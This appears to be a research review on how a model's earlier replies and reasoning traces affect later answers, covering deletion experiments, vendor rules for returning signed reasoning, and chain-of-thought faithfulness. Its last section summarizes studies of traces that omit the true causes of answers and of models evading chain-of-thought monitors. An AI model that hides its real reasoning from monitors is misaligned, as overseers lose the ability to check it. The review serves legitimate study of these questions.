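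In one word problem, a man has an 80-foot tree and can use 80% of it. He cuts that part into 4-foot logs, gets five planks from each log and sells the planks for $1.20 each. The user revealed these facts one at a time. Given only the height, Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It carried the volume through every later turn, arrived at 16.3 logs, and gave a final answer of $97.80. Without its earlier replies, the model divided 64 usable feet by 4, got 16 logs, and reached the correct answer of $96.

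To estimate how common this is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 review 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 had kept an assumption or format from an earlier reply despite a new instruction. Only six cases involved carried-over habits of reasoning. In an example from another model, Qwen3-4B, one reasoning trace listed about 30 ideas in sentences beginning with "Also", and the trace two turns later listed more than 50.

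Long contexts can degrade a model's output regardless of their content, so the researchers ran a control for length. For the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier assistant text with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the new replies. The researchers conclude that the content of the old replies, not their length, causes the problem.

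This control is weaker than it looks. The reviewer was searching for errors carried over from earlier replies, and a random encyclopedia passage contains almost nothing a model would carry over. The researchers also don't report rerunning the same turns with the original history, so some of the flags might have disappeared even with the history unchanged.

### Choosing when to omit replies

Since some turns need the old replies and others don't, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn. It is a simple statistical model whose inputs include the turn number, the length of the history, the type of request, and numerical representations of the new message and the conversation before it. From these it estimates the probability P that the GPT-5 judge would prefer the reply written with the full history. The system then subtracts a charge for length:

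S = P − λ · (l / l̄)

Here l is the number of tokens in the old replies, l̄ is its average across the dataset, and λ sets how much the operator cares about reducing token use. If S reaches a chosen threshold, the model reads the old replies. Otherwise it reads only the user's messages.

With GPT-5.2, the system performed more than 99% as well as always using the full history, with 87% as many tokens. That 13% reduction is small compared with the eightfold reduction from summaries. At a more aggressive setting, the system used 38% fewer tokens and did at least as well as the full history on 92% of turns.

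The classifier predicts poorly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61, and no single input had a statistically significant effect. At the cautious setting, the system may have matched the results of using the full history mainly because it usually kept that history.

### Replaying conversations without the old replies

Experiments on problems with known answers don't need a judge. Several use or imitate the Lost in Conversation benchmark, which splits a complete problem into pieces and has a simulated user reveal one per turn. This setup is the most favorable for deleting the model's earlier output, because by the final turn the user's messages together contain the whole problem.

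*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* is the broadest study, covering six kinds of task and five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. The researchers took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 replays, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

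That small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores on tasks where the model calls software functions rose by 0.223, and all five models improved. Scores on coding tasks fell by 0.133, and four of the five models got worse, probably because the model had already drafted usable code and had to start again, though the researchers did not test this. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 on average across all tasks, while the other four models gained.

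On the tasks graded pass or fail, replacing the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. The net gain was 108 correct answers out of 1,924. As with rewriting, the benefit shrinks as the model gets better. At these rates, a model that solved more than about 78% of its tasks would lose more correct answers than it gained.

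Replacing a long reply with the single word "Acknowledged" also shortens the context, which could help by itself. To test this, the researchers repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068. Word counts only roughly match the number of tokens a model reads, but the result suggests that the gain comes mainly from removing the replies' content.

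Failed conversations might also improve simply because the model gets a second try. To check this, the researchers reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, most or all of which had gone badly the first time. Replacing the replies raised scores by 0.358 more than rerunning the final turn with the history unchanged. This suggests that the replacement itself helps failed conversations, but it provides little evidence about how often deletion ruins good ones.

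The researchers then used Turn Surgery to replace one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting up the task had lowered the score. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates the benefit, because each conversation got about six attempts and the effects were not very consistent. When the researchers repeated 60 of the largest ones, 43 kept the same direction in all three runs. The average across all positions is more informative, with 31.5% of replacements helping, 57.6% changing nothing and 10.8% doing harm. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted the effect of replacing it, so recent replies were not reliably safer to keep than old ones.

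*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a smaller test with a cleaner design. Three models each worked through the same 48 mathematics problems twice, reading both the user's messages and their own replies in the "dialogue history" condition, and only the user's messages in the "fresh prefix" condition. The replies contained the model's written working, so leaving them out removed the visible reasoning as well as the conclusions.

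| Model | With its earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. When Mistral-7B failed, it often repeated its reply from earlier turns that it needed more information, even after the user had supplied the last piece. All three models are much less capable than current ones, and only GPT-4o-mini is closed.

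In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) tested six models, five of them open-weight, by giving them clues about a video one turn at a time. Deleting the models' earlier replies raised accuracy for all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Replacing the replies with "Noted." helped four of the models, but Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy fell from 20.8% to 7.9% because it often copied "Noted." as its final answer.

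### Summaries in place of replies

A summary saves space and keeps the thread of the conversation, but it can lower accuracy. Although Huang and colleagues' results suggest that summaries are a safe middle course, *Agentic Context Management* reports a test where they did worse than the full history. The test used database problems, again revealed in pieces. GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model, solved 56.1% of 107 problems with the full history and 69.2% without its replies. When a model condensed the history after each turn, with instructions to preserve its content, accuracy was 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in another.

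As instructed, the condenser did not point out the replies' mistakes in any of 340 summaries, so the mistakes passed into them. This may explain the difference from Huang and colleagues' results. A one-sentence summary of a long reply omits most of its details, including many of its errors, but the error in the database problems was often a misreading of the request, which a faithful summary preserves.

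A summary can keep answer quality high and still change what the model tells the user. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini answer the last user message from 180 real conversations in three ways: after the full conversation, with no earlier text, and after a summary of at most 160 words. The last two conditions removed the user's earlier messages as well as the replies. GPT-5.5 rated how well each answer satisfied the request on a scale from 0 to 4. The average score was 3.80 with the full conversation, 3.78 with the summary and 3.31 with the last message alone.

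GPT-5.5 also judged whether answers differed in a way that could change what the user does, such as recommending a different product. In this sense, 44.7% of answers from the last message alone and 30.8% of answers from summaries differed from the full-conversation answers. Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so he did not measure how often two answers from the same full conversation would differ. Some of the 30.8% is probably due to this ordinary variation.

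Şenol tested the effect of replacing the conversation history with a perfectly accurate summary. In conversations of 100 turns, GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, had to track changing quantities such as stock in a set of warehouses. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. In the comparison condition, a program with access to the correct answers supplied the exact state of the warehouses before each question, and this text replaced both the model's replies and the user's earlier messages. Accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65% to 71% in this condition.

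The gap is very large, but it can't be attributed to removing replies alone, because the program also shortened the context, dropped 99 user messages by the end, and corrected every past error. A summary written by the model would do less well. The result supports a narrower lesson, that an application that can keep a ledger should give the model the ledger instead of the conversation about it. Without the ledger, a user might not notice the problem, because GPT-4o-mini's replies to the same question became slightly more alike as its accuracy fell sharply.

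Another option is to delete only part of each earlier reply from the model. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) studied how to detect when a user's requirements contradict each other. Keeping the beginning and end of each reply worked better than dropping replies entirely, and keeping full replies brought no further improvement.

### Messages that depend on a missing reply

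Deletion fails when the next message refers to something that exists only in the model's output. For example, a model that can no longer see its draft can't follow the instruction "sharpen sentence 2". *Agentic Context Management* calls such turns referential, as opposed to self-contained. Huang and colleagues found that omitting the model's replies helped with new requests and concrete feedback, but hurt when users referred back without saying exactly what they wanted. *Agentic Context Management* confirmed this pattern on WildChat conversations.

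In a customer-service test, an agent had to diagnose phone problems with software tools. When the researchers removed the tool results along with the agent's earlier replies, the agent repeated its checks until it ran out of steps, and it solved none of the 170 cases they could score. With the full history, the three models (GPT-5.4 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6) solved 68% to 79%.

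In the researchers' own remedy, a separate model first writes down what the user wants, reading only the user's messages. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with that specification. If it finds a problem, the system discards the conversation and starts again from the specification, the parts of the earlier work that seemed correct, and the latest message. On the 107 database problems, this raised accuracy to 75.7%, higher than omitting the replies did. In the customer-service test, every version did worse than leaving the history unchanged.

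The second stage is meant to let the system keep good work, but in practice the system kept very little. The researchers planted one true and one false statement in each test conversation. The system removed the false statement in 123 of 126 cases, but it also removed most of the true ones. The researchers also removed 111 naturally occurring passages one at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. The average effect was close to zero, and a minority of passages caused most of the harm. Turn Surgery found much the same for whole replies. A tool that deleted only the harmful parts would therefore be valuable, but none of these methods reliably identifies them in advance.

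### Judges that read the same history

The first stage hides the assistant's replies because a reviewer that sees them can adopt the errors it is supposed to catch. When the researchers let the model that writes the specification see the replies, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics, from 53% to 11% on coding and from 32% to 8% on databases. With no intervention, the figures were 60%, 16% and 4%. These are single runs on 19 to 25 difficult problems each, but the drops are large. Telling the reviewer to rely only on the user's requirements did not fix the problem.

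This matters for the evidence from real conversations, where a model judges which reply is better. Huang and colleagues' judge read all the earlier replies, so it might have favored answers that continued in the same direction. When they repeated the test with a judge that saw only the user's messages, omitting replies often did as well as keeping them. But this version has the opposite bias, because a judge that can't see an earlier draft can't tell whether the model revised the right sentence.

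Judges also disagree. In *Agentic Context Management*, GPT-5-mini preferred replies written from the rebuilt context to those written after the old replies were simply deleted, by wide margins. In one check, three other judges compared the same pairs, and all three preferred the replies written after deletion.

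## The case for returning reasoning unedited

Most of the evidence for removing a model's earlier output concerns replies in ordinary conversations. Companies that build models for long tasks with tools instead ask developers to send reasoning traces back exactly as the model produced them, because later steps may depend on plans and partial results that appear nowhere else.

Suppose the laptop buyer has an agent handle the whole purchase. The agent looks up two suppliers, works out that the cheaper one can't deliver before the end of the budget year, and requests a quote from the other. The tool calls and their results stay in the context even if the reasoning trace is removed, but only the trace records why the agent rejected the cheaper supplier. Without it, the agent might order from that supplier or repeat the whole comparison.

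MiniMax, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models, gives the fullest version of this argument in a post about its model M2 (2025). According to the post, a trace carries forward plans, hypotheses, constraints and intermediate conclusions. A model that loses them has to work them out again at each step, and becomes more likely to drift from the task and less likely to correct its own mistakes.

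The examples in other developers' documentation are less persuasive. In DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou and then in Guangzhou. The model looks up the date for the first question, and its reasoning for the second uses that date without looking it up again. But the date is also in the earlier tool result and the first reply, so the model could have got it without its earlier reasoning. Earlier reasoning is more likely to matter in long tasks, where the replies include only a small part of the work.

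### Within a turn and across turns

Developers use two schemes for keeping reasoning, which Fireworks AI calls interleaved and preserved. The interleaved scheme keeps the model's reasoning, including any between tool calls, until the user sends another message. The preserved scheme keeps the reasoning across user messages.

Suppose a user asks question u₁, and the model writes trace c₁ and reply s₁. The user then asks u₂, the model writes trace c₂ and makes tool call a₂, and the tool returns result r₂. When the model continues, its context contains:

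- Interleaved: u₁, s₁, u₂, c₂, a₂, r₂
- Preserved: u₁, c₁, s₁, u₂, c₂, a₂, r₂

Both include c₂, because a tool result does not end the turn, even when an interface such as Anthropic's formats it as a user message. The interleaved scheme drops c₂ only when the user asks a third question.

MiniMax and Anthropic use "interleaved thinking" in a different sense, for a model that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. MiniMax recommends keeping that reasoning across turns, which is the scheme Fireworks AI calls "preserved."

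Developers have been moving toward keeping reasoning from earlier turns. GLM 5.1 and 5.2 drop old reasoning by default, while GLM 5.3 keeps it. Qwen 3.6 supports both options, and Qwen 3.8 27B keeps old reasoning by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes how the server discards the reasoning of older models, such as o3 and o4-mini, after each turn. OpenAI changed the default with GPT-5.6, which receives its reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic made the same change with Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5.

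The trend is evidence of what developers expect to work. It may also make deletion riskier, since a model trained mostly on conversations that include old traces was trained on fewer without them. Fireworks AI tells developers to train a model with the same scheme for handling old traces that they will use when serving it. If accuracy falls after a deletion, the model may have lost information it needed, or conversations with missing traces may simply have been rare in its training.

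Keeping old reasoning takes up space in the context, and providers charge for it as input. OpenAI suggests limiting the model to reasoning from the current turn when it no longer needs reasoning from earlier turns. But a history that only grows at the end works well with caching.

### MiniMax's scores

MiniMax tested M2 on five benchmarks, keeping its earlier reasoning in one condition and discarding it in the other.

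| Benchmark | Task | Kept | Discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 | +2.2 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service with a simulated user | 87 | 64 | +23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | Assistant tasks with several steps | 75.7 | 67.9 | +7.8 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 | +6.0 |

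All five scores rose, with large gains on τ²-bench and BrowseComp. But the benchmarks other than τ²-bench normally give the model one request and let it work with tools until it finishes, so removing reasoning only when a user sends a new message would remove almost nothing. MiniMax doesn't describe its procedure in detail, but the lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, BrowseComp, GAIA and xBench presumably come from deleting reasoning in the middle of a task. The interleaved scheme never does that, so these four scores don't help much in choosing between the two schemes. The simulated customer in τ²-bench sends several messages, so that result is more relevant to keeping reasoning across turns, though it may also include the effect of deletions within a turn.

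MiniMax doesn't report margins of error or the number of runs. This matters most for SWE-bench Verified, where the difference is 11 tasks out of 500. The company also had a commercial reason to publish, since it was explaining some users' poor results with M2 and recommending its own API. Independent measurements, such as those by Li, Jia and colleagues, are better evidence of how much deleting reasoning hurts performance.

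MiniMax attributes much of the problem to OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which many applications used. The format had no way to send reasoning back, so the applications dropped it without anyone deciding to. Xiaomi's notice to developers, *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*, lists 11 affected products, including Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI. People using such tools may have had a model's reasoning deleted throughout a session without knowing it.

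### A bug that deleted Claude's reasoning

Anthropic made a similar mistake in its coding agent, Claude Code, and described it in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On March 26, 2026, the company shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, so that the session would be cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the software cleared the reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the software also cleared the reasoning behind the current work.

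The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

The case is valuable because it comes from real work with closed models, which few experiments cover. However, it has no control group. For most of the same period, Claude Code also ran with a lower default reasoning effort, which users had complained about separately and which could have caused some of the reported decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the complaints at first, partly because unrelated experiments made the bug harder to see. Anthropic had planned to delete old reasoning once in each idle session, so it evidently considered a single deletion acceptable in exchange for a faster restart.

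Anthropic tells developers that keeping old reasoning doesn't hurt performance, but it gives no figures to support this. Huang and colleagues' work on context pollution is a reason to doubt the claim. However, most of their examples involved replies rather than reasoning traces, so their work doesn't establish whether keeping old reasoning hurts Claude's performance.

### Rules for readable traces

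Several Chinese developers return the full reasoning as readable text, in a field separate from the reply, and have detailed rules for sending it back. Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models* gives the rules for the company's Kimi models as of July 2026. DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's rules are also from 2026.

| Model | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Not kept |
| Kimi K2.6 | Ignored unless the developer asks to keep it |
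| Kimi K2.7 Code and Kimi K3 | Always kept |
| DeepSeek V4 | Ignored after turns without tool calls, required after turns with them |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2 and V2.5 | Required after turns with tool calls |

DeepSeek and Xiaomi return an error if an application leaves out reasoning they require. Xiaomi says it has this rule because missing reasoning can make the model worse at following instructions and more likely to hallucinate, but it publishes no measurements. Moonshot AI tells developers to return all the reasoning within a task, even for K2.6 with its default setting, and makes returning it optional only for earlier turns.

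The same edit can therefore affect different models differently. Deleting the tax step from an old trace would have no effect in an ordinary conversation with DeepSeek V4, but it could change the answer if the model had used a price-lookup tool in that turn.

Under these rules, developers are supposed to return reasoning exactly as they received it, but any developer who can read the text can also change it. The published rules include nothing like the signatures that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use to control what developers send back. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also publish the weights of many of their models, so researchers can edit traces freely by running one of those models without the company's server.

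### Signed and encrypted reasoning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic return reasoning in a form that developers can't read. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3's output includes encrypted representations of its reasoning, called thought signatures, which the developer sends back in their original positions. The server rejects a request if a tool call that requires a signature lacks one, but it checks only the current turn. Signatures on ordinary text are optional, although Google warns that omitting them may reduce quality. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says the checks are stricter in Gemini 3 to improve tool use.

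A developer can still give Gemini 3 a history containing actions it never took. Google provides a placeholder that skips the check, for developers who want to add a tool call Gemini didn't make or bring in a conversation from another model, but it strongly discourages using it.

OpenAI's hosted models produce encrypted reasoning items. Developers can request a summary but never see the raw trace. Starting with GPT-6.2, the server removes a reasoning item if someone has inserted or edited text anywhere before it. Deleting whole earlier items does not alone trigger removal. If the buyer changes "12 laptops" to "15 laptops" in the first message, GPT-6.2 loses the reasoning that came after it. If the buyer only deletes that message, the reasoning can stay, although it refers to a request that is no longer there.

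OpenAI presents this rule as one of its safeguards against distillation, the use of one model's output to train another. The rule would be strange if its only aim were to keep the model's reasoning consistent with its history. Also to guard against distillation, OpenAI's server removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family, a less capable model or another organization. The response lists what the server removed and why, so developers can check, but a user reading the conversation on screen might not see any difference.

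### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Anthropic's version, preserved thinking, is stricter. Anthropic returns each stretch of Claude's reasoning as a thinking block with an encrypted signature, which the server has long used to verify that Claude wrote the block. On the newest models, the server also checks the text before the block, which Anthropic calls the prefix.

The prefix consists of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of the available tools and every earlier message. If S is the system prompt, T the tool descriptions and m₁, m₂, … the messages, a thinking block in message j passes only if

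S′ = S, T′ = T, and m′ᵢ = mᵢ for every i < j

where the primes mark the versions in the new request. An edit to message 3 therefore invalidates the thinking blocks in all later messages but leaves those in messages 1 and 2 valid. The rule has the same shape as the effect of an edit inside a transformer.

Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists the usual causes of a failed check, most of which come from software rather than from a person editing the conversation history. Some applications insert a reminder for one turn and then remove it, or rebuild the list of tools between requests. Others replace old turns with a summary while keeping recent turns and their reasoning word for word. Anthropic thinks this last practice, called client-side compaction, is probably the most common reason applications need to change.

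When a block fails, the request can fail too. Resending it doesn't help, and neither does fixing the application if the saved history still contains the edit. The developer can tell the server to drop the failing blocks, and Claude then answers without that reasoning. Removing the first failing block and all later ones by hand has the same result. Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning can make the model produce considerably more tokens, and it recommends the option only as a stopgap.

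A thinking block is also tied to the model that produced it. On Anthropic's own platform, Claude Fable 5.1 can use reasoning from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't use reasoning from Fable 5.1. If a conversation switches to a model that can't use a block, the server leaves the block out without returning an error. The block becomes usable again if the conversation switches back. Some recent models also tie their reasoning to the customer's account, partly because a leaked transcript could otherwise expose private information in its hidden reasoning.

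The prefix check applies to all API accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic's technical documentation also lists Mythos 5.1 as covered, but the company's announcement omits it. The Claude app and Claude Code manage the blocks for their users.

OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, says some providers of Fable 5.1 enforce the check and others don't yet. It advises developers not to assume that edits to the history will succeed.

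Anthropic's stated purpose is to protect its models against unauthorized distillation, while MiniMax argues that models work better with their earlier reasoning. If performance were the only concern, a warning would be enough, and the server could let developers keep the reasoning after correcting a typo in an early message. Under preserved thinking, a developer who makes that correction can continue only without the later reasoning, which MiniMax and Xiaomi say harms the model. Evidence that old reasoning is useful therefore supports sending it back by default, but it doesn't by itself support the prefix check. The case for the check depends on how much distillation it prevents, and Anthropic has published no figures on that.

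### Correcting the laptop total under these rules

On Claude's newest models, the buyer can't delete the tax step from the trace, because the interface shows only a summary of the reasoning or nothing at all. Developers can't get around this by writing the beginning of the model's next reply, because Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject such requests. Several recent models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply.

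The buyer could try adding the tax exemption to the original question. The thinking blocks from turns 1 and 2 both follow that message, so both fail the check. If the application is set to drop them, Claude receives the corrected question followed by the old replies of $11,664 and $3,336, with no working for either. This removes the mistaken tax step along with the explanation of the extra $864. A capable model might work out that 12 laptops at $900 come to $10,800 and recalculate everything. Otherwise it could use the old $3,336 to answer the question about monitors.

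Editing the latest reply causes a different problem. Suppose the buyer changes $3,336 to $4,200 before asking about the monitors. The reasoning for that reply comes before it in the history, so under the rule as Anthropic states it, the reasoning block should still pass. Claude would then read a hidden calculation ending in $3,336, followed by a reply with the buyer's figure of $4,200. The buyer can't see or remove this contradiction.

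The method that follows the rules is to leave the history unchanged and add a new message saying that the organization pays no sales tax. This keeps all the earlier reasoning available, including the correct multiplication. The tax step also stays in the context, so the method works only if the model acts on the correction. Models often failed to do that in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but a newer model with its full reasoning available may respond better to a plain correction.

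### Costs to users and researchers

Anthropic acknowledges that developers can have legitimate reasons to change earlier context, and it offers alternatives for the common cases. Developers can add or remove tools during a conversation, give new instructions in a later message, and have the server summarize old turns. OpenRouter describes a temporary version of the instruction message. The model sees it for only one turn, but it stays in the saved history so that the prefix doesn't change. Anyone who reads that history later needs to know that it includes an instruction the model stopped seeing.

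These replacements work better for developers maintaining software than for users who want to correct a particular statement. None of them removes a mistaken claim from an earlier message while keeping the reasoning that followed. A user who works with an agent for hours and then finds an error in the first instruction has to add a correction, give up the later reasoning or start again. Giving up the later reasoning may be right if all of it depends on the mistake, but if most of it concerns something else, the user loses useful work because of one changed sentence.

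The rules also make some outside research harder. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced a model's old replies with "Acknowledged" to measure their influence. If a researcher tried this with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 while keeping the old reasoning, the first replacement would cause all the later reasoning to fail the check. The experiment would then measure the effect of losing both the replies and the reasoning. Removing the reasoning from both conditions would make the comparison fair again, but the experiment would no longer show how the models behave with their reasoning in place.

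Researchers without special access can still test the effect of deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Outside tool use, Anthropic allows developers to leave out reasoning from earlier turns, although they can't remove a block from between two that they keep. Only Anthropic and researchers to whom it gives access can change one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

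## The case that a trace is not a record of the computation

Some researchers reject the assumption that a trace shows how the model reached its answer. People who want to rewrite old reasoning and people who want to preserve it both tend to make this assumption. Changing one step of a trace to see whether the answer changes makes sense only if that step had something to do with the answer.

Critics of editing argue that a trace can leave out what drove the answer, so correcting the trace may leave the real cause unchanged. They also argue that the corrected text describes reasoning that neither the user nor the model carried out.

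In the laptop conversation, the real reason the model added tax might be a delivery address in the hidden instructions. Deleting the tax step could still give the buyer the right total of $10,800, but the address would stay in the context, and the model might well tax the monitors. The stored trace would also show 12 × $900 leading to an untaxed total, although the model did that multiplication while calculating a taxed total and the buyer may have done no arithmetic at all.

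A user who only wants a better next answer can accept this argument, because the edited trace is then a new input that works if the model follows it. The argument has more force against a user who believes they have learned from the edit why the model went wrong. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a trace supports that kind of diagnosis only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the model's decision. A trace that gives three of four causes can still read well, and nothing in the text shows the reader that one is missing.

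### Tests inside the model

The early evidence dates from 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted biases in their prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, and found that the answer changed often on some tasks but hardly ever on others.

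Those experiments changed text and looked at the text that came out. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, instead changed the hidden states, the internal vectors that a model computes for each token. They tested eleven open-weight models, mostly from the Phi and Qwen3 families:

1. The model processes a question with a trace and, separately, without one.
2. The researchers overwrite the hidden states at the trace's tokens with states from the run without a trace, one layer at a time.
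3. They measure how far the log-probability of the reference answer falls. Call this Δₜ.
4. They repeat the procedure on an equal number of random tokens outside the trace. Call this drop Δᵣ.

Each layer's score is then

CMI = max(0, Δₜ − Δᵣ) / (Δₜ + Δᵣ)

or zero if both drops are too small to measure reliably. A score of 0 means that overwriting the trace did no more damage than overwriting random text.

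Most scores were close to that. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, the average across layers ranged from exactly 0, for Qwen3-4B, to 0.123. Training mattered more than size. Phi-4 scored 0.0065, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which is about a quarter as large but trained for reasoning, scored 0.082. On questions that invite common misconceptions, almost all scores were near zero. On grade-school mathematics, scores tended to be higher for problems that needed more calculation.

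These figures overstate the case against traces, because a model can read the trace in its early layers and move what it needs to other positions. Overwriting the trace's tokens after that has no effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a low score does not necessarily mean the model bypassed its trace. The layer-by-layer plots also cover only 20 questions, and the results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

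Qwen3-4B, the model that scored zero, had a very different result in another study. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave it chains of facts about invented words, such as "The r of X is Y", and had it follow two to six links to an answer, stating each link as it went. They then took the hidden states from a run in which one link led somewhere else and copied them into the original run, at the words where the model had stated that link. If the final answer depended on the stated link, this should change the answer to one particular alternative. It did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they copied the same states to a random position.

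The difference in tasks probably explains most of the contrast. A model may be able to answer a StrategyQA question from memory, but it cannot remember facts about newly invented words. The measures also differ, since one team looked for damage and the other for a specific new answer. Neither number is a general measure of Qwen3-4B's faithfulness.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the same steps as ordinary text, as a user would, and the answer flipped in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the original step mattered, because a model that rereads a changed transcript may go along with it. If so, in about one in nine cases, a user would see the answer change and wrongly conclude that the old wording had caused the old answer. Part of the gap may arise because copying hidden states is an imperfect intervention, since only 83% of answers flipped even when the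 researchers applied it to the underlying fact in the prompt. The gap was widest, at 20 points, on the easiest problems.

A trace can also omit causes of the answer that researchers can find by other means. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified concepts that were active inside five models both when the models reasoned in writing and when they answered directly. Removing these concepts showed how much they contributed to the answer, and the models did not always put the important ones into words.

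### Right answers after wrong traces

If models derived their answers from their traces, training them on wrong traces should ruin their answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested this on small open-weight models. Each question came with a passage or a list of facts, and a program wrote a short trace stating the question's type and which fact answered it. For the wrong traces, the program chose a wrong type and an irrelevant fact. The final answer in the training data was always correct, even when the trace was wrong.

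One question asks where else a man worked while he was employed by a university from 1965 to 1966. The list shows that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. After training on wrong traces, Llama-3.2-1B twice cited his 1959 job at an air force college and then answered "History Museum of Armenia".

Accuracy on the three sets of questions was as follows:

| Questions and model | Trained without traces | Trained on correct traces | Trained on wrong traces |
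|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the seven rows, so the content of the training traces made some difference. But wrong traces never came close to ruining a model's performance, and in five rows the model did better with no trace than with correct ones. These are mostly tasks that a model can do without writing anything down.

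The training also taught the models to disregard their traces, because an irrelevant fact always preceded a right answer. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to write a trace that has nothing to do with its answer, but it does not estimate how often ordinary reasoning models do this. Bhambri and colleagues report that their group got similar results, even after reinforcement learning, in companion experiments that trained models from scratch to solve mazes. They also tested the models trained with wrong traces, found no statistically significant link between a correct trace and a correct answer, and concluded that the two are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to detect a link does not show that none exists, and the result for the Llama model was not far from significant.

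*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) provides related evidence from models not trained on nonsense. It found no consistent association between how unfaithful a trace was and whether the answer was correct, so a user who edits a trace and gets the right answer has learned little about whether the new trace is faithful. It did find that the link between trace and answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer.

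### When the model needs the trace

Defenders of traces reasonably object that much of this evidence comes from tasks that were too easy. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes traces that rationalize an answer from traces that compute one. A model that can answer at once doesn't need to write a trace, but one that can't has to work through intermediate results, which it can store in the trace.

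In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly suggests thinking of a trace as a tool rather than as the model's account of itself. A person who multiplies large numbers on scrap paper isn't trying to explain anything, but their notes still show most of what they did.

METR tested the idea by giving three models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight Qwen3 235B, mathematics problems that each model had failed ten times in a row, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer. Others had to be worked out, such as an email in which the answer is the solution to a brainteaser plus four. METR counted a clue as requiring a trace if the model gave the clue's answer a probability of no more than 1% when it had to answer immediately. Across 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which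 the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

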